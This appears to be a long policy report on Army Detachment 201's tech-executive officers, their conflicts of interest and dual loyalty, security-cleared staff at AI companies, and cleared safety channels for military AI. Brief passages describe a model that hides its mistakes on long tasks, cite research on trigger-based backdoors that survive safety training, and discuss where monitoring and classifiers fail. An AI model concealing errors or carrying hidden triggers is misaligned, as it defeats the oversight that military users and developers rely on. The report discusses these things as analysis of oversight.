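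Recusal does the least to stop members from using what they learn on duty to benefit their companies. Section 208 covers only what a person does as a government officer. Suppose a member spends a week with a unit, finds that soldiers have stopped using a rival's device because it overheats, and then moves his company's engineers onto a cooler design. In moving them, he has not taken part in a government matter as an officer, so section 208 does not apply. Other rules forbid officials to use nonpublic information for private gain and protect companies' bids, and secrecy law protects classified information. But he may not be able to tell how much of his decision came from that week, and an investigator would find it even harder. The conflict is part of the program's design, because the Army wants executives to spend time with units and learn about problems like this.

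The second cohort includes Sam Pullara, whose firm, Sutter Hill Ventures, invests in other companies. What he learns about the Army's needs could help him choose which startup to back, including one that did not exist when he filled in his disclosure form.

### Possible remedies

The Army usually replies that members make no purchasing decisions. If officials enforce that separation, it prevents the crudest abuse, in which an executive steers a contract to his own company. Army contracts also go through contracting officers, and losing bidders can challenge an award. But section 208 covers advice as well as decisions, so the reply addresses only part of what the law forbids. It also doesn't address the strategy problem, because officials decide what to buy before they choose a vendor.

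The Army has also argued that the executives' corporate ties are no more problematic than those of other reservists, some of whom work for defense contractors. That is legally right, but in practice an ordinary reservist who works for a contractor rarely has the power to redirect the company's products, and the Army does not usually create a unit so that senior leaders can hear that reservist's views.

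Divestment, meaning selling the investments that cause a conflict, is the most thorough option. Warren quoted the Office of Government Ethics as saying that it is "strongly preferred" over recusal because it is "a complete remedy." That is true for members who have left their companies, such as Weil if he still owns part of OpenAI. Bosworth and Sankar would also have to resign, because selling would remove their personal stake but not their employers', but the Army set up the unit for people who keep their jobs. Divestment would be expensive, since special Government employees cannot use the tax deferral that other officials get when they sell assets to resolve a conflict.

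Public disclosure would let outsiders check how the Army handles conflicts of interest. Warren could challenge Obadal's plan because nominees for such posts file public reports, and his showed what he owned and roughly what it was worth. Detachment 201's members file OGE Form 450, which is confidential and does not ask for the value of their assets. Generals normally file public reports, but not if they serve 60 days or fewer in a year, so a higher rank alone would not have changed this. Full disclosure would intrude on the privacy of people who serve two weeks a year, and it might deter engineers and founders with complicated finances.

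A published recusal list would be a much smaller burden. For each member, the Army could name the companies and subjects the officer must avoid, without dollar amounts. Soldiers in a meeting would then know when a member ought to leave, and a competitor could object if one didn't. The Army's Alex Miller has already described Sankar's restriction in an interview, so secrecy is not much of an obstacle. A list would also help the Army. Officials warned Military.com that perceived favoritism could taint future deals and sour relations with competing contractors, and Dru Brenner-Beck, a retired Army lawyer, told USA TODAY that she would have questions if she were one of those competitors.

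Lawmakers are considering tighter rules, mainly for the awards themselves. In August 2026, they asked the inspector general about proposals in a Senate bill, including whether these would have prevented the Pentagon's equity investments since 2025 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process*, 2026). Rules on awards would probably not cover an executive who tells a general that the Army needs more AI. To address such advice, the Army could publish a summary of each member's strategic advice, with secret details removed, and invite other companies and independent experts to respond before acting on it.

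## Dual loyalty when an executive is also an officer

Dual loyalty means owing duties to two bodies that can demand incompatible things, whether or not money is involved. Andrew Bosworth must obey his Army superiors while on duty as an officer and serve Meta's interests as its chief technology officer. The Army might want him to keep a plan secret, for example, when Meta would want to hear about it. If Meta gave up all its military business, he would probably have no financial conflict left, but he would still owe both duties.

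### The idea in military medicine

Most careful thinking about dual loyalty concerns doctors who are also military officers. *Dual Loyalty among Military Health Professionals* (London, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2006) defines it as a conflict between a clinician's duties to a patient and obligations, "express or implied, real or perceived," to a third party such as an employer or the state.

Dual loyalty can arise without any financial interest. *Military Medical Ethics*, the Institute of Medicine's record of a 2008 workshop, describes a soldier who was knocked unconscious by a bomb. Six weeks later he is stable but still has daily headaches and sleeps badly, and another blast could do him much more harm. He asks for a different job, but his unit is desperately short of experienced soldiers, and his commanders press the doctor to send him back on patrol. An Army psychiatrist told the workshop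 that the commander makes the final decision but usually relies on the doctor's recommendation. The doctor has no financial stake in that recommendation, so financial disclosure would not help.

Edmund Howe, who writes on military medical ethics, sorts these conflicts into three types. In some, such as deciding whom to treat first in battle, doctors should put the military's needs first; in others they should consider only the patient; and in the rest they should use their discretion. London and colleagues object that Howe gives an individual doctor no way to tell which type applies. When a commander says that the mission requires something, the doctor usually cannot check. An executive is in much the same position when a general says that soldiers urgently need a new model.

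They also reject the US military's view that medical ethics bind people who treat patients but not those who advise commanders or interrogators. They think a doctor's obligations come from training, authority and society's expectations, whatever the job. Bosworth wrote in 2025 that he had accepted his commission "in a personal capacity," according to Task & Purpose. That fairly describes his appointment, but he still has his knowledge of Meta's models when he serves as an officer.

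The comparison with doctors has limits, because doctors have licenses, a code that puts patients first, and professional bodies that may defend them. When a Navy nurse refused to force-feed hunger strikers at Guantánamo Bay in 2014, the Navy considered discharging him, but dropped the case after the American Nurses Association took his side. *Advancing Medical Professionalism in US Military Detainee Treatment* recounts that the Pentagon had already asked its Defense Health Board to review clinicians' dual roles. In 2015 the board recommended excusing clinicians from procedures that violate their professional ethics. AI executives have no license or shared code, and nobody has settled whether they should put users, shareholders, soldiers or the public first.

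### Duties, sympathies and appearances

People use "dual loyalty" for at least three different problems, and each needs its own remedy.

A person has competing duties when two bodies each have a right to demand something of them and they cannot satisfy both. Good character doesn't resolve the conflict, so someone has to change one of the duties or take the decision away from that person.

An executive can have divided sympathy without anyone demanding anything of her. For example, she might spend a week with soldiers whose equipment keeps failing, then think of them when her safety team asks for another month of testing. Her sympathy could improve or distort her judgment, so a second decision maker is a reasonable precaution.

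When there is a mere appearance of dual loyalty, the executive's judgment is unaffected, but her staff cannot be sure of that. The word "mere" is a little misleading, because if an engineer keeps quiet on the assumption that she will side with the Army, the company never gets his warning, even though he was wrong about her.

### What the Army can demand

Civilian officials take an oath similar to the officer's, so the oath alone probably adds little. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, matters more because an officer can be prosecuted under it for disobeying an order.

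That code covers a part-time officer only some of the time. Under the U.S. Code's *Persons subject to this chapter*, it applies to people ordered to duty from the date they have to obey the order, and to reservists during inactive-duty training and while they travel to and from it under orders. For most of the year, then, the code does not apply to members of Detachment 201. The Army can still order reservists back to face charges for what they did on duty, but according to FindLaw's *Persons subject to this chapter*, a court-martial can sentence them to confinement only if the service secretary approved that order.

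Officers are required to obey only lawful orders. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets the rules for military trials, an order must relate to military duty and may not interfere with private affairs without a valid military purpose. A general could order Bosworth to write a report on drones or keep an exercise secret, but an order to release a Meta model would almost certainly be unlawful.

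The U.S. Code's *Reserve Components Generally* allows reservists to be called up in war, national emergencies and other times of need. A call-up would take an executive away from the company entirely and make them subject to military law at all times.

A reserve officer may not be able to resign quickly. The resignation takes effect only when the Army accepts it, and the Army can refuse while the officer still owes service. During a mobilization, the president can also suspend departures. An officer who stops regular training may move to the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of people the Army can still call up in a war or declared emergency. For smaller mobilizations, the U.S. Code (2023) lets the president call up only those members of the pool who have volunteered for a designated group. If Bosworth's two jobs became incompatible, Meta would be much easier to leave, because he could resign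 the same day.

Article 88 makes it a crime for a commissioned officer to use "contemptuous words" against the president, the vice president, Congress, the secretary of defense and certain other officials. The maximum penalty is a year's confinement and dismissal, according to Joseph L. Jordan's *UCMJ Article 88*, a page from a military defense law firm. For officers on active duty, the article also applies outside working hours. In 1965 a court-martial convicted a lieutenant who had carried a sign against President Johnson at a protest while off duty and in civilian clothes.

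The article does not forbid even strong criticism of policy if it is not personally contemptuous. An executive in uniform could therefore say that a model is too unreliable for combat, but should not call the defense secretary a fool for buying it. The executive could say both while working at the company on a day with no military duty.

### What the company can demand

Executives owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In 2023 a court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, held that corporate officers must also report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. But the usual rule that employees must pass on information does not apply when doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else. Military secrecy would very likely count as such a duty, so the company would not receive the information.

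Published safety commitments are of limited help. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Meta, OpenAI and other developers promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds they had set. Companies have mostly used such thresholds for dangers like help with biological weapons. A model that mistranslates a dialect on a battlefield would probably not cross any of them. The promises were also made by companies, and it is unclear what those promises require of an individual executive who learns something the company doesn't know.

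### A planned use for which the model is unfit

During a week in uniform, an executive might learn of a secret plan to use his company's model to translate intercepted radio calls and identify which speakers are fighters. He might also remember that when his company tested the model on the dialect used in those calls, it got about one sentence in six wrong, often by dropping the word "not."

The executive is not allowed to tell his company about the plan, and the company's test results are confidential too. The company would probably be glad to warn a customer, but he cannot explain why he is asking. If he had time, he could perhaps get permission to share test results with military customers in general.

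The conflict-of-interest rules apply to advice that would cost his employer money as well as advice that would earn it some, so he may have to recuse himself even when he is the only person in the room who knows that the model will fail. The sensible course is to tell the officer in charge that he has to stay out, and that the Army should ask the company how the model performs on this dialect before going ahead. A prosecutor would be very unlikely to object to that, but no rule clearly requires the executive to say even that much.

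If he speaks up, the people in the meeting will know but his company will not. If he says nothing, perhaps nobody will ever find out, because the Army does not know about the tests and the company does not know about the plan. His duties to the two conflict here, and the easiest way for him to avoid breaking any rule is to say nothing.

### A vote on releasing a model the Army wants

Suppose an executive has one of five votes on whether to release a model. The safety team wants two more months because the model sometimes hides its mistakes on long tasks. The Army wants the model next month, and she votes to release it.

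The executive is not on duty when she votes, so military law does not apply, and nobody could lawfully order her to vote either way. The government's conflict-of-interest rules do not cover what she does for her company either. Corporate law requires her to act in good faith for the company, and company policy may require her to disclose outside posts. The law does not settle whether her commission makes her unfit to vote. Courts ask whether a decision maker's ties to someone else have compromised her judgment, and two weeks' service a year for trivial pay may well not be enough to show that.

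The problem for an executive who is also an Army reserve officer is mostly divided sympathy between the company and the Army, which is hard to separate from ordinary commercial pressure. The company wants the Army's money, so a colleague who has never served in the military might vote the same way she does.

Her vote may depend on secrets she cannot share with the other four. She may have seen soldiers rely on an older system that makes worse mistakes. That would be a good reason to release the new model early, but the others could not check whether the comparison was fair. Or she may have learned that units plan to supervise the model much less than the company assumes, and vote no without being able to explain why.

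Her colleagues would know how she voted and that she was an officer, but not how much her commission had influenced her, and she might not know either. *Dual Loyalty of Physicians in the Military and in Civilian Life* argues that people greatly underestimate how far a doctor's loyalty can shift from a patient to a third party. Executives are unlikely to be better judges of themselves. She should probably tell the committee what she can about military needs and leave the vote to the others.

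### An objection to a manager who is an officer

Suppose an engineer thinks his company hasn't tested its model enough to let it help choose targets. Under company policy, he should raise this with his manager, who is also a reserve captain.

The captain has no military authority over the engineer and no general duty to report his objection to the Army. But the law gives the engineer little protection. Most private US employers can dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, and an ethical objection is protected only if a whistleblower law covers it.

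A 1994 federal law bars employers from denying people jobs, promotions or benefits because of their reserve service, so the company could be breaking the law if it took the captain's team away for that reason. It could legally give all staff a second person to bring objections to instead.

The captain might be the best person in the company to hear the engineer's objection, since someone who knows how soldiers choose targets may see the danger at once. But the engineer can't know that and may say nothing, in which case neither the captain nor the company would learn of the objection. The company could find out how common this is only by asking staff, preferably anonymously, whether they had kept any objections to themselves.

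Company doctors have a similar problem. At the 2008 workshop, Myron Harrison of ExxonMobil said that doctors in large organizations typically report to another doctor, which partly insulates them from business priorities, while those in smaller ones often report to executives responsible for profits. An AI company could likewise send objections about military use to someone who is not a military officer and has no sales target.

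### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The closest evidence comes from Israel and involves no member of Detachment 201. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud service or its AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, with help from an outside firm.

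On August 6 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200, roughly the equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure. A few days later it reported that senior Microsoft executives doubted what some Israel-based staff had told them. According to the summary in Arab News, the executives questioned whether those employees had felt more loyal to their country than to Microsoft. The Guardian used leaked documents to identify several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200, all of whom had said online that they had served in the unit or were reservists in it.

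Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled some of those services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, did not change those findings.

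Microsoft has published no finding that any employee lied or withheld information. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that the inquiry examined divided loyalties, but Microsoft's final summary does not mention them. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, was leaving after an investigation. Investigators had questioned him about a claim that local managers were not fully transparent about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Globes relied largely on unnamed sources. Halverson's *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe* reports that neither Haimovich nor Microsoft linked his departure to the inquiry.

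Microsoft's headquarters seems to have known less than some of the company's staff. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the business and human rights institute IHRB, says that some engineers were apparently aware that the data included raw intelligence. But loyalty is only one possible explanation. Sales staff have reasons not to endanger a large account, and employees who were asked about harm in Gaza may not have thought to mention storage in the Netherlands. Secrecy law may also have kept them from answering. Microsoft is now reviewing how it manages security clearances in certain countries so that employees understand the requirements, which gives that last explanation some support.

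Microsoft would not look at the ministry's data, to protect customers' privacy, so it relied heavily on its own records and its staff's accounts. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not access. Microsoft has since let employees anonymously report concerns about the use of its technology to a separate group, which would help the engineer whose manager is a captain.

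### The case for executives in uniform

Reservists have always had other employers, and some of those jobs created far more serious conflicts of interest than working at Meta. In one Congress around 1970, 130 members held reserve commissions while they voted on the military's budget. Opponents of the Vietnam War sued over this, and in 1974 the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they lacked standing. In 2006 the highest military court ruled that Lindsey Graham, a senator and Air Force reserve officer, could not also serve as a military appeals judge. He gave up the judgeship, which was incompatible with his Senate seat, but kept his commission. Companies could similarly keep executives who are reserve officers out of particular decisions.

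*Whose side are you on?*, an article on military medical staff, notes that doctors' duties as clinicians and officers mostly do not conflict. The same is probably true of the corporate and military duties of executives who spend two weeks a year advising on supply chains.

An officer who understands a model's limits may also prevent misuse. Commanders may see only demonstrations that work, while someone who has built these systems knows that a fluent answer can be wrong. An executive in uniform can warn them during planning, and officers may trust that warning more than a salesman's assurances. Without the commission, nobody at the meeting about radio calls would have known about the dialect. This seems the best argument for the program, but it cannot apply to Shyam Sankar while the Army bars him from AI work.

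Defenders can add that executives can sympathize with the military without being officers. Someone who badly wants American soldiers to have the best tools will consider that when voting on a release anyway, and if the person holds a public commission, colleagues at least know where to look for bias. This is a good answer to worries about sympathy, but it doesn't address orders, which bind the executive only because of the commission.

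There appears to be no public case of a Detachment 201 member suppressing a safety concern. Critics have mostly complained about contracts and access. The lack of a case counts only slightly in the members' favor, because an outsider would probably have seen nothing wrong in any of the three imagined situations.

London and colleagues think it is untenable to leave such conflicts to individual doctors, and want a panel with civilian members to decide them. An AI company could start with a simpler step. Before an executive takes the oath, it could write down which release decisions the executive will stay out of and who else will hear objections to military use, and share this with staff.

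## Security-cleared workforces at AI companies

Detachment 201 has seven members. Far more people in the technology industry hold security clearances, but no AI company is known to publish how many of its employees do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the best-documented case because it sued the Pentagon in March 2026 and described its government work in court.

### How a company gets cleared staff

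A company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it for a particular contract that requires access to classified information. A startup can't easily win classified work before it is cleared, but it can supply a company that already does such work. Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud services, according to German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*.

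The sponsored company then has to disclose its foreign ties on a standard government form, including whether foreigners own 5 percent or more of its voting shares, whether any directors or executives are not US citizens, and how much it earns or borrows abroad. AI developers have much to disclose, since Anthropic's investors include Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and OpenAI's include SoftBank of Japan. The form does not cover the nationality of ordinary engineers.

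Next, the company names the people responsible for secrets. Its senior manager, the official in charge of its insider threat program, and the facility security officer who runs the security program day to day all need clearances at the company's level. Most directors don't need one if the board formally resolves that they will not have access to classified information. A company can therefore hold a Top Secret clearance while most of its board is not allowed to know what the classified work involves.

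Security vetting can take a long time. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Individual employees go through the investigation and decision described earlier. They fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, drug use and debts, much of it going back seven or ten years. A company can avoid most of the wait by hiring people who already have clearances. That works well for security officers and former military engineers, but few leading AI researchers already have a clearance when they are hired.

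Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Management Specialist* indicates what happens after employees are cleared. The specialist briefs them on the rules, adds them to or removes them from individual classified contracts, and upgrades their access. The specialist also receives reports of foreign travel and foreign contacts, and handles anything that continuous vetting finds. When employees leave classified work, the specialist debriefs them, which normally includes a reminder that the duty of secrecy continues.

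Cleared people must report close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals, which could be a particular nuisance at an AI company. They don't have to report a colleague from Canada or India just for working at the next desk, but they may have to report a real friendship. Some cleared researchers will presumably find it easier to see less of their foreign colleagues outside work, even though nobody has asked them to.

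### What is known about Anthropic

Anthropic advertised for the "second hire on the industrial security team since the program's inception." The job covered contracts with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, including work with compartmented information. Anthropic wanted someone with an active Top Secret clearance and offered $180,000 to $230,000 a year.

A two-person team suggests a small program, though it is weak evidence of how small. One security officer can look after a hundred or more cleared people, particularly if software does some of the paperwork, and Anthropic wanted the specialist to use Claude for that. The advertisement would fit a program with anywhere from a few dozen to a couple of hundred cleared employees, but not several thousand.

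In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on March 9, Anthropic said that the government had "consistently provided" the clearances its staff needed for classified work. It said these were still in place, ten days after the president had ordered every agency to stop using its products. Anthropic also said that in 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to evaluate a model with the Department of Energy in a Top Secret environment. So at least a few people connected with that project could discuss the results at that level, but the complaint does not give the number who worked for Anthropic.

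Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, made a stronger claim in a sworn declaration later that month. AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals* reports him as stating that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had built the models meant for classified use. Ramasamy had spent six years at Amazon Web Services handling AI for government customers, so he probably knew a fair amount about competitors. But he was speaking for one side in a lawsuit and had no inside knowledge of rival companies, and "built" might mean anything from training a model from scratch to adjusting an existing one.

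If he was right, most of the engineers who best understood the other companies' models lacked security clearances in March 2026. Someone else would have had to install those models on secret networks and tell the developers as much about any problems as the rules allowed.

### The other companies

The other developers have disclosed much less. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements like Anthropic's, each worth up to $200 million. The agreements show that the companies wanted military work, but a company can develop a prototype without handling classified information.

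The War Department's agreements of May 2026 are better evidence because they put eight companies' models on classified networks, which gives agencies a reason to sponsor clearances. The agreements do not show how many people each company needs to clear, and a contractor could do much of the installation. Neither Anthropic nor Meta is among the eight.

OpenAI promised security-cleared engineers and safety researchers as part of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. It has not published how many such staff it has.

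Google set up a subsidiary for government customers in 2022. A subsidiary can hold a facility clearance and employ cleared staff while the parent company's researchers remain uncleared. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is headquartered in London, so many of the people who know those models best are probably not US citizens.

SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, has launched secret satellites for years and must have a large cleared workforce. But those employees mostly work on rockets and satellites, so their clearances don't indicate how many of the people developing xAI's Grok models are cleared.

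Microsoft has long run separate clouds for secret data, and in 2024 it put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies. As with Claude, one company's cleared staff ran a model that another company had trained. Microsoft may well have more cleared employees than any of the AI startups, but most of them probably did not help develop GPT-4.

In late 2024, Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models. Because anyone can download the models, the agencies and contractors could run them on a secret network without any cleared Meta employees. Andrew Bosworth's commission is therefore not evidence of how many of his engineers are cleared.

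Palantir is a useful comparison because it has done classified work for most of its existence and advertises many jobs that require a clearance. In its annual reports, it warns investors that it could lose business if the company or its staff failed to keep the clearances that contracts require. Even Palantir does not publish how many of its employees are cleared, only its total headcount.

Secrecy does not seem to prevent AI companies from publishing a figure for cleared staff. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, has for years told investors roughly what share of its employees hold clearances. AI companies could do the same, although a total would mix salespeople, installers and researchers. The number of cleared people on the safety team, and whether the team's head is one of them, would be more useful for judging safety.

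### What job advertisements can show

Without published counts, people have turned to recruitment data. Employers placed 88 advertisements on ClearanceJobs that mentioned Anthropic or related skills in the first three months of 2026, compared with 89 in all of 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department*. At that rate, the 2026 total would be nearly four times the 2025 total.

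Most of these jobs are outside Anthropic. The article attributes the hiring to companies that install and run AI systems for the government, such as Leidos, Booz Allen and KBR, though it does not break down the 88 advertisements by employer. Of those advertisements, 61 also mentioned OpenAI. An employer that wants someone who can work with both companies' models is probably a contractor that uses whichever one the customer prefers.

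One advertisement can also cover several openings, or an opening that nobody fills. Some employers may want a programmer who uses Claude to write code, rather than someone to run Claude for intelligence analysts. Leidos alone placed 1,225 advertisements that mentioned Google's AI tools over about four years, which suggests either very high demand for Google's models or, more likely, a loose definition of the tools.

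The advertisements do suggest that much of the cleared workforce around an AI model works outside the company that made it. German describes startups that clean up secret files so a model can search them, or that test and debug the systems built around it. The hypothetical researcher from the beginning might easily work for one of these firms. Her employer would then have no safety team responsible for the model itself, and she would need permission to tell the developer what she had seen.

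### Who is left out

Only US citizens can get security clearances, but a company can ask the government to give a non-citizen limited access to classified information. The person must have a rare skill that a specific contract urgently needs, and no suitable citizen can be readily available. Some AI researchers could qualify on those grounds. The access goes no higher than Secret, which rules out Top Secret projects, and it excludes intelligence information. The government must also be willing to release the material to the person's own country, so a Canadian researcher has a much better chance than a Chinese one.

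Non-citizens appear to be a large part of the research staff at AI companies. MacroPolo, a former think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The country of a person's first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and many of those educated elsewhere will have become US citizens since. Even so, probably at least a quarter of the researchers at a typical lab are foreign nationals.

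Naturalized citizens can get clearances, but officials weigh whether a foreign government could pressure them through relatives abroad. An American whose parents live in Shanghai can expect harder questions than one whose parents live in Ohio, and may decide not to apply.

Others don't apply for clearance, perhaps because they dislike giving the government a decade of personal history or object to military work. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that a group of Google engineers had refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. If engineers like these stay away from classified projects, the people who work on them will on average be more comfortable with military uses of AI. They may still be careful and outspoken about a faulty model. But if a company hears no objections from its cleared staff, that may be partly because some of the people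 most likely to object never applied.

Problems can arise when employees with security clearances lack the expertise to judge the work they oversee. In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems holding sensitive but unclassified data. American "digital escorts" with clearances entered the commands for them, but often lacked the technical knowledge to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days. An AI company could have a milder version of the same problem if a cleared employee sees a model fail but has to describe the failure vaguely to the uncleared colleague who could explain it.

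### Export controls on a company's own staff

In June 2026 the government went further and barred non-citizens from using models that were not secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that export controls would apply to the company's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers because it saw no other way to comply.

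DW reported that Anthropic understood officials to be worried about a "jailbreak," a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Taken literally, the order would have kept the company's foreign safety researchers from using the model to study that problem.

The block appears to have been temporary, since Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.2, on general sale by November. Export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens, so green card holders might have kept their access under the order, depending on its exact terms, even though they could not have gotten a clearance.

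### The argument about Anthropic's foreign employees

In March 2026 the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk, as part of its defense of the decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

The concern has some basis. China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a government can threaten relatives who still live in the home country. Someone who helps train a model might also be able to do lasting damage. In 2024, Anthropic researchers showed that a model trained to misbehave when it sees a particular trigger can keep doing so after standard safety training. Such a hidden flaw in a military model would be very hard to find.

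Ramasamy replied that Anthropic's personnel go through the same government vetting that access to classified information requires. This is an incomplete answer about foreign nationals, since most of them cannot get a clearance. He presumably meant only that the people who prepare models for classified networks are vetted. Anthropic's complaint describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for those networks. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, and the company's wider research staff presumably trained the original. So even if cleared staff built the classified version, as Ramasamy claimed, foreign nationals could have helped shape what it learned.

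A bigger weakness in the Pentagon's argument is that it applies to nearly every leading AI developer. OpenAI and Google also employ many foreign researchers, and the Pentagon signed agreements with both for classified networks two months later. It had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled for Anthropic, said that by August the government was relying on only one factor unique to the company, a lack of trust. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it on military systems, and Anthropic can't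 alter it afterwards. These tests would probably catch a model that performed badly in general, but they might miss one that misbehaved only in response to a secret trigger.

Foreign staff therefore seem a poor reason to single out Anthropic, but a fair reason to ask which people at every AI developer can change a model's training data and code. A company could record who makes each change and require a second person to approve it. Unlike a rule based on citizenship, this would also guard against an American employee who took a bribe, and it would let foreign researchers keep looking for safety problems.

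### Plans to clear more people

The government does not appear to have published any plan in 2026 to give more AI company staff security clearances. The closest is the planned AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts, who would presumably need clearances for classified work. Some might come from AI companies, but the need-to-know rule could still keep them from seeing how their employers' models perform on projects they don't work on.

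Officials also want to shorten the wait for clearances, which would help companies that have citizens ready to apply. Anthropic's 18 months suggest that new companies need to start well before a model is in use. An agency could specify in the contract that some of the developer's safety researchers need access to the project. This would give it grounds to sponsor their clearances at the start, before anyone had found a fault.

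## Cleared staff as a safety channel between company and government

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI posted some of the terms the next day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), engineers with clearances will help the government use the models, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." (Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.)

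In a cleared channel, safety information passes between an AI company and the government only through staff with security clearances. The hypothetical researcher who noticed that a model was leaving out reports could be one of them. Whether her presence would help depends on details that OpenAI has mostly not given.

### What OpenAI has published

Under OpenAI's three "red lines," the Pentagon may not use the company's models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce these limits, OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It also keeps control of its "safety stack," the protections around a model, including programs called classifiers that detect particular kinds of use. The cleared staff provide "additional assurance," and the researchers will help improve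 the systems over time.

OpenAI has not said how many cleared people it will assign or what they will see. They might read soldiers' prompts and the model's responses, or only the alerts from the classifiers. It is also unclear whether they can stop a use they think is dangerous, and whether they report to the company's safety team or to the people who sell to the government. OpenAI may be using "in the loop" in the usual engineering sense, that a system needs a person's approval before it acts, or it may mean that a researcher takes questions from the engineers once a week.

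The contract clauses that OpenAI quoted cover lawful use, weapons and surveillance, but not cleared staff, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has a duty to admit these staff or has simply agreed to let them in. On March 2, after criticism, OpenAI added stricter language on surveillance but nothing about what the cleared staff do. It also announced that the Pentagon would set up a working group with AI companies and cloud providers.

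The full contract is not public. *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, an article in The Intercept, reports that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, first promised a fuller explanation of the terms and then wrote that she had no obligation to share contract language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told the outlet that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024 and its article is openly hostile, but it is right that outsiders cannot check the company's account. Some of the contract may have to stay secret, but the number of safety researchers and the name of the office they report to probably don't, since OpenAI has published whole clauses about surveillance.

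### What the channel needs

Cleared staff can protect people from a dangerous model or a dangerous use of one only if they have:

- sight of how the military actually uses the model
- the skill to judge what they see
- a way to inform company leaders, who may have no clearance
- the authority to act, or quick access to someone who has it

### Sight of actual use

A company can have clearances and still be unable to see how its model is used on a classified network. Anthropic had both a facility clearance and cleared staff, but in April 2026 it told a federal appeals court that once a partner had put Claude on such a network, Anthropic could not access the model, see how anyone used it, alter it or turn it off. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company could influence the military's use of Claude only before deployment.

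The military's version of Claude included a monitoring tool that gave each prompt a risk score. But the tool could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's contract terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of finding out whether anyone was breaking those terms.

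Anthropic had a motive to stress how little it could see, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military operations. But the government produced no evidence that it could see more, and the California court treated the point as undisputed.

OpenAI's arrangement should be better in this respect. Its models stay in the cloud and it runs its own classifiers, which it says will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. That claim is plausible for blatant misuse, but verification is harder when a red line depends on purpose. The contract bars the "intentional" surveillance of Americans, but a request to match names with addresses may look the same whether the names belong to foreign agents or American protesters.

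Malfunctions are even harder to detect than misuse. If an analyst asks for a summary of forty reports and the model leaves out six, the request is innocent and the answer looks fine, so there is nothing for a classifier to flag. To catch the omission, someone would have to compare the summary with the original reports, and the need-to-know rule may bar OpenAI's researchers from reading them.

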